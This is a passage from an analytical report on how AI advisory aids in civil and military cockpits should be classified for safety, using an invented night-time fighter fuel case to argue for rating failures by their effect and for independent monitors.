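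EUROCAE's consultation notice does not specify which assurance levels the standard will cover. EASA plans to use industry standards to fill the gaps in its own guidance. If the published standard gave developers a credible method for levels A and B, EASA would have less reason to keep its limit on trained models. It might then approve aids whose wrong advice could be hazardous or catastrophic, provided developers did the work those levels require.

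A development standard is unlikely to settle how to rate advice, because engineers choose the severity category before they need to know how to train and test the model. If they wrongly rate the aid as minor, they could still follow the new standard perfectly at level D.

### Comments from pilots and industry

Pilots' associations want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other aircraft system. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) take this position in a joint paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They also consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety-related use. EASA is more permissive, since it accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a model fully and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means.

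The associations would let an AI system present options to a pilot but "never a fixed outcome". The system should also show how it selected the options and its confidence in them. This protects the pilot's authority but may not prevent reliance. The aid in the Hamburg experiment offered up to three airports, and most of the pilots who had only its recommendations still relied on it too much. The rule would also suit urgent warnings poorly. If an AI version of TCAS offered two manoeuvres instead of one, the crew could lose seconds choosing, and their choice might conflict with the other aircraft's manoeuvre.

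ECA and IFALPA recognise that over-reliance is dangerous, and they recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can and cannot do. This is sensible when pilots can see an aid's weaknesses. But if an aid is right 999 times in 1,000, a pilot who accurately judges its reliability will trust it almost completely and may still follow the one bad recommendation. Calibrated trust can't replace an independent check when that error could be fatal.

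The associations' stronger point is that as long as pilots answer for the outcome of AI-assisted decisions, they must have a matching degree of control over the system and understanding of it. A low severity rating that relies on pilots catching errors can leave them responsible for errors they have no means of seeing in the cockpit.

Industry has said less publicly about advice. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators, told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 requires a comprehensive risk assessment covering traditional failures and new hazards specific to AI. The team did not ask for lighter treatment of advisory functions. But CAE's main interest is in training, and the makers of aircraft and avionics would bear most of the cost of certifying a cockpit aid.

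Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 or Level 3A system to receive approval before 2035. If he is right, new AI in civil cockpits will be almost entirely advisory for the next several years, and EASA's treatment of Level 1 will matter far more than its rules for teaming. The ECA would welcome such a delay, since it warned in the same article against rules that might seem to give AI even limited operational authority.

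### Combat aircraft

None of these civil texts binds combat aircraft. EASA wrote its concept paper for activities under the EU's Basic Regulation on civil aviation, which excludes military flights unless a member state chooses to apply it to them. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. Military authorities may still borrow from civil work, and the European Defence Agency's white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) includes a section on the European standards committee for AI.

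An air force could easily use much of EASA's guidance on training data and model testing, but the limit on criticality would be harder to accept. A wrong cue to fire could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, so a trained model that produced firing cues would probably exceed the limit unless an independent system could stop the mistake. An air force that wanted the cue anyway would have to set the limit aside and decide for itself how much assurance the model needed. Classifying the cue as Level 1 would not help with that decision, because the level reflects only that the pilot pulls the trigger.

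## Classifying by effect: the proposals, a worked case and the objections

Classification by effect is another way an air force could rate a cue to fire. Engineers would rate an advisory function by what happens if the pilot follows a wrong output, whatever role the design documents give it. None of the civil or military authorities described so far has adopted this as a general rule, but parts of it appear in their guidance, and engineers can work out the rest by analysis.

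### What the rules would require

The central rule would be to assume that the pilot follows wrong advice unless the developer has shown that a check works. The nearest official text is the FAA's instruction to consider a crew who respond late or not at all. Extending it to a crew who act promptly on bad advice is this report's inference, but a modest one, because in both cases the crew have not recognised the failure. Under the FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), a policy on optional equipment for small aeroplanes and helicopters, evaluators similarly assume that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is, and assess the consequences.

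Engineers would also list misleading advice as a separate failure condition from loss of the aid. They already do this for other equipment. Under the NORSEE policy, for example, applicants have to identify and assess all foreseeable failure conditions, and the FAA gives loss of function and misleading information as examples. Treating a recommendation as information in this sense is again this report's interpretation. Without the separate entry, a developer can write "aid fails, pilot reverts to normal procedures" and appear to have covered everything, although that line covers only loss of the aid.

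A stricter rule would allow crew credit only on evidence from a simulator. The FAA says that complex cases may need simulator tests, but its guidance does not require them for every aid whose unchecked error could be hazardous or catastrophic. One argument for requiring them comes from *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study for NASA by engineers from Honeywell and the research institute SRI International. The engineers examined civil flights in which an automated system takes over some or all of one pilot's work, and thought that productive dialogue between pilots and such a system could be validated only through simulation, experiment and experience.

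Simulator evidence can disprove a claim for crew credit much more easily than it can prove one. The claim fails if three of the first ten pilots follow a planted error, but even if 30 pilots in a row reject the error, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about one in ten would follow it.

Under the last rule, engineers would reclassify an aid when its use in service changes. The FAA suggests collecting in-service data on new kinds of system so that manufacturers can relax precautions that turn out to be excessive, but the same data could also justify a higher rating. Alves and colleagues come closer to the rule, since they want developers to keep updating the hazard analysis throughout the life of a fleet. They also propose letting pilots explicitly register disagreement with the automation, for later study. A long decline in registered disagreements with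 a decision aid might mean that its advice had improved or that pilots had stopped checking it. To tell which, analysts would need to know how good both the accepted and the rejected advice had been.

Reclassifying an aid does not by itself raise its software from level D to level B, because level B requires extra work during planning, requirements and testing. If pilots came to rely on a fielded aid more than its developer had assumed, the operator would probably have to restrict its use or add an independent check while the developer repeated the work.

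### A fighter short of fuel at night

The following case and its numbers are invented. A single-seat fighter is returning from a mission at night with 1,600 kg of fuel. Its recovery adviser, an AI aid that recommends where to land, ranks an airfield 150 nautical miles away first and predicts that the fighter will arrive with 700 kg. Landing takes 250 kg and a second attempt would take another 300 kg, so the predicted margin is 150 kg.

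But the fighter is still carrying two empty external tanks, and the model was trained mostly on fuel consumption from flights without them. It predicts that the engines will burn 45 kg a minute, but the extra drag makes them burn 60. After 20 minutes the fighter will arrive with 400 kg of fuel, enough for only one landing attempt. If mist hides the runway on the first approach, the pilot will run out of fuel before completing another and will have to eject. The second airfield on the list was nearer, and the fighter would have had fuel to spare there.

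The table below shows how two engineers might classify this failure. The case borrows the civil categories, which do not bind a military programme.

| | By nominal role | By effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | The aid shows a wrong fuel figure | The aid overstates the fuel on arrival, and the pilot commits to an airfield where a second approach is impossible |
| What the pilot does | Compares the figure with the fuel gauge and corrects it | Follows the advice, unless the developer has shown that a check works |
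| Circumstances | Not specified | Night, mist, little fuel, one pilot |
| Worst effect | Slightly more workload | Loss of the aircraft, and perhaps of the pilot |
| Civil rating | Minor, level D | Catastrophic, level A |
| US military rating | Influential software, index 3 | Redundant fault tolerant, index 2, if there are several independent protections; otherwise arguably semi-autonomous, index 1 |

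A developer might object that most flights with this error would end in a normal landing, so the rating should be hazardous. But when a developer rates a condition as hazardous because it greatly reduces safety margins, the FAA expects them to show that the aircraft and crew can still keep it from becoming catastrophic. Here, the pilot has no way to do that once the first approach fails. The FAA also tells engineers to treat bad weather and long diversions as factors that make a failure worse, so the classification can't assume clear weather and full tanks.

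The engineer who trusted the pilot has a point, because the fuel gauge is correct throughout. Halfway to the airfield it reads 1,000 kg, and a pilot who had worked out that it should read 1,150 kg would notice the shortfall. Whether this earns crew credit depends on the three conditions described earlier. There is an indication, but the pilot has to calculate the difference to see it. A simulator test could show how many pilots do so on a busy night. Time is the worst problem, because by the halfway point the nearer airfield may be too far behind to reach. A procedure requiring the check before the pilot commits to an airfield would be more likely to meet the conditions than a general duty to watch the fuel.

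### How much depends on the pilot

The earlier formula, *p* × *q*, treated every followed error as harmful. A third factor allows for the flights that end safely:

harm rate = rate of wrong advice × share that pilots follow × share of followed advice that ends in loss

Suppose the recovery adviser gives dangerously wrong advice once per 1,000 flight hours, and the aircraft is lost on one in ten of the flights where the pilot follows that advice. The last column assumes a fleet that flies 20,000 hours a year.

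| Share of wrong advice that pilots follow | Harm rate per flight hour | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻³ × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 × 10⁻⁵ | Nearly two a year |
| 10% | 10⁻³ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ | One in five years |
| 1% | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ | One in 50 years |

Losses in the second row are one-ninth of those in the first, but that reduction is too small to justify moving the failure condition down even one severity category. The probability limits for neighbouring categories differ by a factor of 100, so an aid rated one category too low would be allowed to give wrong advice 100 times as often. To offset that, pilots would have to reject 99 per cent of the wrong advice.

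The formula shows how the result depends on the pilot. Like *p* × *q*, it is not an accepted means of compliance, because it quantifies crew errors. A regulator might also reject the factor of one-tenth, since the FAA normally wants applicants to treat the bad weather as certain.

Averaging the rate of wrong advice over whole flights can also hide risk. If the adviser is wrong on one return in 500 and each flight lasts two hours, the average is 10⁻³ per flight hour, but the pilot uses the aid only at the end. For failures that matter only in certain phases, the FAA applies the limit to each flight and does not let applicants spread the risk over the remaining hours, so the figure to compare with the limit would be 2 × 10⁻³ per flight.

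A more serious difficulty is that the factors are probably not independent. Pilots may be most likely to follow the aid when doing so is most dangerous. Suppose that a fifth of the wrong advice comes on misty nights, when pilots follow 90 per cent of it and half of those flights end in loss. The rest comes in good weather, when they follow 10 per cent and always land safely. On average, pilots follow 26 per cent of wrong advice, and a tenth of it would end in loss if they followed it all. Multiplying these averages by the rate of wrong advice gives a loss rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true rate is 9 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times as high. An experiment in easy conditions could also underestimate the risk.

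### Changing the design

The project can continue after a high rating, but the developer must add a safeguard besides the pilot before the aid goes into service. A fuel error is one of the easier mistakes to guard against.

The most direct answer is an independent fuel check. A short conventional program could take the fuel on board, the measured fuel flow and the time to the airfield, and calculate

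1,600 kg − (60 kg per minute × 20 minutes) = 400 kg

The program contains no trained model, and it needs no data on external tanks because the measured fuel flow already reflects their drag. If the result is below the 550 kg needed for two approaches, the program removes the recommendation and alerts the pilot, who still has time to choose the nearer airfield.

This check fails if the gauge is wrong, since a reading 300 kg too high would put the same error into both the aid and the program. The FAA lists sensors that supply several systems among the common causes that engineers must look for, and it counts failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The program would therefore need a second source, such as the fuel loaded before take-off minus the total measured by the flow meters. That total should come from a sensor other than the gauge, and someone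 would still have to check what happens after refuelling in the air.

Another answer is to show the pilot limits instead of a single recommendation. The display could mark which airfields the fighter can reach with fuel for two approaches, which with fuel for one and which not at all, and leave the choice to the pilot. This is analysis, not a rule any regulator proposes for decision aids, though the helicopter experiment described earlier gives it some support. But the limits are calculated too. If the same model calculated them, the distant airfield would appear in the safest group, and the pilot would choose it because of the model's error. Showing limits may reduce how often pilots follow an error, but it doesn't change what happens when they do, so the severity rating should stay the same unless the limits come from an independent source.

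The developer could also have the aid withhold its advice when the pilot has no time to check it. The FAA allows designers to suppress alerts in phases of flight, such as take-off, when knowing about a problem or acting on it would be more dangerous than not knowing. Applying this to recommendations would extend it beyond alerts. It would also take the aid away from a pilot who is tired, short of fuel and most in need of help, so a better design might make the recommendation earlier, while several airfields are still within reach. If the aid does withhold advice, it has to notify the pilot, who may otherwise take the absence of a message as good news.

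### A simple monitor with a high assurance level

The fuel program is a monitor, and it allows engineers to put the most demanding development work into a small conventional program and less into the trained model. Alves and colleagues describe a fuller version, called a simplex architecture. A sophisticated main channel normally does the work, and the system switches to a simple, less capable but predictable backup channel when a monitor detects trouble. The safety argument then relies on the monitor and the backup, with little or no reliance on the main channel. For the fighter, the backup could be a list of the nearest open airfields, with the fuel on arrival calculated from the measured flow.

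Simplicity matters for a mathematical reason. Engineers cannot multiply the failure probabilities of two complex programs, because a situation that is hard for one may be hard for the other. Two models trained on the same flights would probably both misjudge the effect of the external tanks. But a program can be simple enough for engineers to be confident that it has no relevant fault at all. Alves and colleagues cite a proof that multiplication is then legitimate:

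chance that both fail ≤ chance that the main channel fails × chance that the monitor contains a fault

They add that estimating the two numbers can reintroduce dependence, which engineers can often handle with cautious estimates. The work they cite illustrates the method with a real incident fairly similar to the invented case, in which an airliner's highly redundant fuel management system failed.

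The aid itself still needs to be reliable when it has a monitor. If it gave wrong advice once in 1,000 flight hours, pilots followed all the wrong advice the monitor missed, and a tenth of that advice ended in loss, the monitor could miss only one error in 100,000 to bring the harm rate down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the developer first reduced wrong advice to once in 100,000 hours, the monitor could miss one error in 1,000.

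Civil practice has rules for dividing assurance levels between such parts. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the current standard for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754B, keeps the general principles for assigning levels, while the detailed method has moved to ARP4761A. Engineers first identify a functional failure set, which *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation at an FAA conference, defines as the part or group of parts whose faulty behaviour leads to a failure condition. In the fuel case, the set consists of the adviser and the monitor, because both must fail before the pilot receives a wrong recommendation without a warning.

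The developer then has to show independence, and the previous revision, ARP-4754A (2010), distinguishes two forms of it:

- **Functional independence** means that the parts work from different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement cannot defeat both. If the adviser and the monitor both took 550 kg as the minimum for two approaches and the true figure was 700 kg, they would not be functionally independent in this respect.
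- **Item development independence** means that the parts differ enough in design and development for one programming or design error not to affect both. Two programs that used the same faulty library for calculating distances would fail this condition.

If both conditions hold, the usual scheme for a catastrophic failure condition lets the developer put one member at level A and the other no lower than C, or both at level B. If a member's failure could do harm that requires a higher level, either alone or in some other failure condition, that member needs the higher level. The developer could therefore put the fuel monitor at level A and the trained model at C. This matters for civil aids because EASA's initial limit excludes models at levels A and B.

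A monitor can fail without anyone noticing. PTC's *Figure D10* explains the standard fault tree for this situation. The order of events matters because a working monitor catches a wrong output, but if the monitor has already failed, the wrong output reaches the pilot. A self-test before each flight shortens how long a failed monitor can go unnoticed, and the FAA prefers automatic checks of this kind to checks by the crew.

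Alves and colleagues want engineers to analyse the monitor's false alarms as well as its missed alarms. A false fuel alarm could lead a pilot to turn away from the only airfield with clear weather, and pilots who heard frequent false alarms would learn to ignore real ones. The list of failure conditions should therefore include "monitor rejects a sound recommendation", with its own severity.

### Putting the pilot's check into the safety argument

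Alves and colleagues found that engineers make an assumption much like "advisory only" about cockpit automation generally. They assume that when an autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects, returning control to the pilot is safe. Conventional hazard assessments mostly do not examine this assumption. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed probes. The pilot flying misread the situation and kept the aircraft in a stall until it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

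The proposed remedy is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Engineers start with a claim, divide it into smaller claims and support each with evidence. Under DO-178C, by contrast, developers carry out a set list of activities, and the argument connecting those activities to safety remains implicit.

For the recovery adviser, the main claim might be that an overstated fuel figure will not cause the loss of the fighter. Three smaller claims could support it:

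1. The monitor detects any overstatement that would leave too little fuel for a second approach.
2. The alert arrives while the pilot can still reach another airfield.
3. The pilot notices the alert and changes course.

Tests and analysis of the monitor could support the first claim, and range calculations could support the second. The third needs evidence about pilots. If that evidence is missing, any reviewer can see the gap in an assurance case, but an ordinary assessment can obscure it by describing the aid as "advisory only".

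Alves and colleagues hold the argument to a standard they call indefeasibility. The engineers must have looked so thoroughly for ways the argument could fail that they can't imagine any new information that would change their minds. People who build an argument tend to look for support for it, so the researchers recommend that others deliberately challenge it. For the adviser, a reviewer might ask whether both fuel estimates depend on one sensor, or whether pilots silence the alert by habit after a month of false alarms.

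An assurance case does not determine the severity category, and it can be persuasive even when its evidence is weak. The research also covered airliners, not fighters, and systems more ambitious than an aid that only advises. The part of an assurance case that is useful for classification by effect is the obligation to write down what the pilot is supposed to do and then prove it.

### Trained models and the highest assurance levels

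One objection to classification by effect is that it may require the impossible. If wrong advice is catastrophic, the software needs level A, and developers may have no way to get a trained model to meet it. Code analysis in the American military scheme faces the same problem. As Alves and colleagues explain, a developer could test every line of the program that runs a neural network and still know little about whether the network had learned the right thing.

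The difficulty of certifying the software is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't justify a lower rating. The severity category describes what happens to the aircraft, such as a fighter crashing because it ran out of fuel, and that outcome is the same however hard the software was to certify. Aviation has also gone without capable technology before because nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. Alves and colleagues give the example of flight control software, which has to respond differently in slow flight after take-off and in fast flight at altitude. A single adaptive program could adjust to both, but regulators consider such programs insufficiently predictable, so manufacturers use as many as 30 separately certified sets of control rules and add complex logic to move smoothly between them.

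A monitor can avoid the problem when a simple program can check the danger directly. For example, arithmetic can determine whether the fighter will have enough fuel on arrival. Alves and colleagues point out that assurance is strongest when the monitor checks something close to the main safety claim.

The objection still largely holds for advice that no simple program can check, such as whether an aircraft beyond visual range is hostile. A monitor could check related facts, such as whether the target is flying too fast to be the type of aircraft the model identified. Alves and colleagues suggest a similar approach for a car's camera system, in which a monitor would use the car's position and a map to predict landmarks and check that the system reports them. They acknowledge that this shows only that the system is running and interprets its surroundings with some accuracy. Classification by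 effect may therefore imply that a trained model can't yet produce a cue to fire without a separate means of identification. An air force may dislike that conclusion, but it follows from the state of the technology and the consequences of a mistake, which a lower rating would not change.

### Whether every map becomes critical

Another objection is that "assume the pilot follows it" could apply to any information a pilot uses. A pilot could fly into a hill because of a misprinted map, run short of fuel because of a poor forecast or land at the wrong airfield because of an old photograph. If the map, the forecast and the photograph all deserve level A, the scheme no longer distinguishes anything, and developers will ignore it.

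The wording of the rule already prevents the worst of this, because the assumption holds only until the developer shows that a check works. The existing ratings also suggest that judging information by its effect does not give everything the most severe rating, since misleading vertical speed is rated only major and misleading broadcast weather only minor.

To apply the rule, an engineer would ask what a pilot who believed the wrong output would do next, and what could then prevent that action from causing an accident. The table below applies the rule to four outputs that a recovery adviser might show. The ratings are illustrations, not official classifications.

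| Wrong output | What a pilot who believed it would do | What stands between that and an accident | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old photograph of the airfield buildings | Look for the wrong hangar after landing | Everything that normally guides taxiing | Minor or no safety effect |
| An airfield shown as open when it is closed | Fly towards it | A radio call to the airfield before the pilot commits to it, if the procedure requires one and crews demonstrably make it | Minor with the call, up to catastrophic without it |
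| A safe height for the descent that is too low | Descend towards high ground in cloud | An independent terrain warning, if it works in time | Catastrophic unless the developer shows that it does |
| Too much fuel on arrival | Pass the nearer airfield | Nothing, without a monitor | Catastrophic |

The closed airfield case shows that a simple procedure can justify a low rating, provided the developer supplies evidence that crews make the call.

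Part of the objection still holds. A moving map that shows high ground is only a picture, but pilots may steer by it at night, and two reasonable engineers could disagree about what a pilot would do next. The developer can reduce this disagreement by watching how pilots use a prototype before choosing the category. Errors in plain data will usually belong in a less severe category than errors in a recommendation, because a pilot who has only the data must still do some reasoning that could expose the error. There are exceptions, such as a misleading attitude display.

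### Aids that would save more lives than they cost

The hardest objection to answer is that strict classification could keep useful equipment out of the cockpit. The FAA took this objection seriously in general aviation, which includes private flying. Its *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* (2022) calls the high cost of certification a significant barrier and reports a joint government and industry committee's view that safety technology can bring substantial benefits, "often with minimal risk". Angle of attack indicators, which help a pilot see how close the wing is to stalling, were an early success. According to the FAA's *Fly Safe*, the agency simplified their approval in 2014, and more affordable versions came onto the market.

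The NORSEE policy extended this approach to other equipment in 2016. Its premise is that the benefits of an optional device should outweigh its risks. The manufacturer can propose an industry standard for the design and declare that the product meets it. The FAA can then approve the product without first auditing the factory. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, supported the draft policy because easier installation could help prevent loss-of-control accidents, which AOPA said caused 40 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation.

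This policy gives developers of AI aids a narrower precedent for lighter treatment than its premise suggests. The simplified route is open only if the worst failure condition is minor, and the FAA wants evidence for that even though the equipment is optional. Anything with a more severe failure condition goes through the ordinary safety assessment. The policy also excludes airliners. Croft, in *Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, describes one product that came through the simplified route, a sun visor for a small twin-engined aircraft. It differs from an AI decision aid, which could lead a pilot to fly to the wrong airfield.

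Extra fuel quantity indicators are a closer comparison, because the FAA lists them among the devices that may qualify. Such an indicator supplements the approved gauge, and its instructions must forbid pilots from using it as a substitute. Operators can't take operational credit for it, meaning they can't use its presence to relax other requirements. A recovery adviser that combined fuel, wind and distance into a recommendation would also formally supplement the gauge, but pilots would have good reason to use its answer in place of their own calculation. A placard that reads "not for use as a primary instrument" states the nominal role, but an engineer can't use it to predict what pilots will do.

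The ban on operational credit would also be a sensible condition for a military aid. If a squadron reduced its fuel reserves because the aid was usually accurate, it would lose the safety benefit that justified installing the aid.

Even with all these conditions, the argument from net benefit can conflict with the civil limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Suppose that without the adviser a fighter fleet loses 20 aircraft per million flight hours because pilots misjudge their fuel, and that the adviser would prevent 15 of those losses. On the earlier figures, with pilots following 90 per cent of the wrong advice, it would cause 90 new ones, so nobody should install it. With a monitor that caught 99 per cent of the wrong advice, the adviser would cause about one loss per million hours and still prevent 15. Yet its harm rate would be 9 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is 900 times the civil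 limit, so a regulator who applied that limit strictly would reject an aid that saved about 14 aircraft per million hours.

Classification by effect doesn't have to produce that outcome, because rating a failure and deciding whether to accept its risk are separate decisions. Under the American military method, an official can accept the risk of a failure that is still recorded as catastrophic. An air force could field the adviser on those terms, provided that it had measured the benefit with pilots who had used the aid long enough to rely on it, and that it kept counting both the losses the adviser caused and the losses it prevented. Civil rules leave less room for accepting such a risk, and passengers who have not agreed to it have good reason to prefer that. Rating the failure as minor would also get the adviser into the cockpit, but the developer would not have had to build the monitor,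 and without the monitor the adviser causes more aircraft losses than it prevents.
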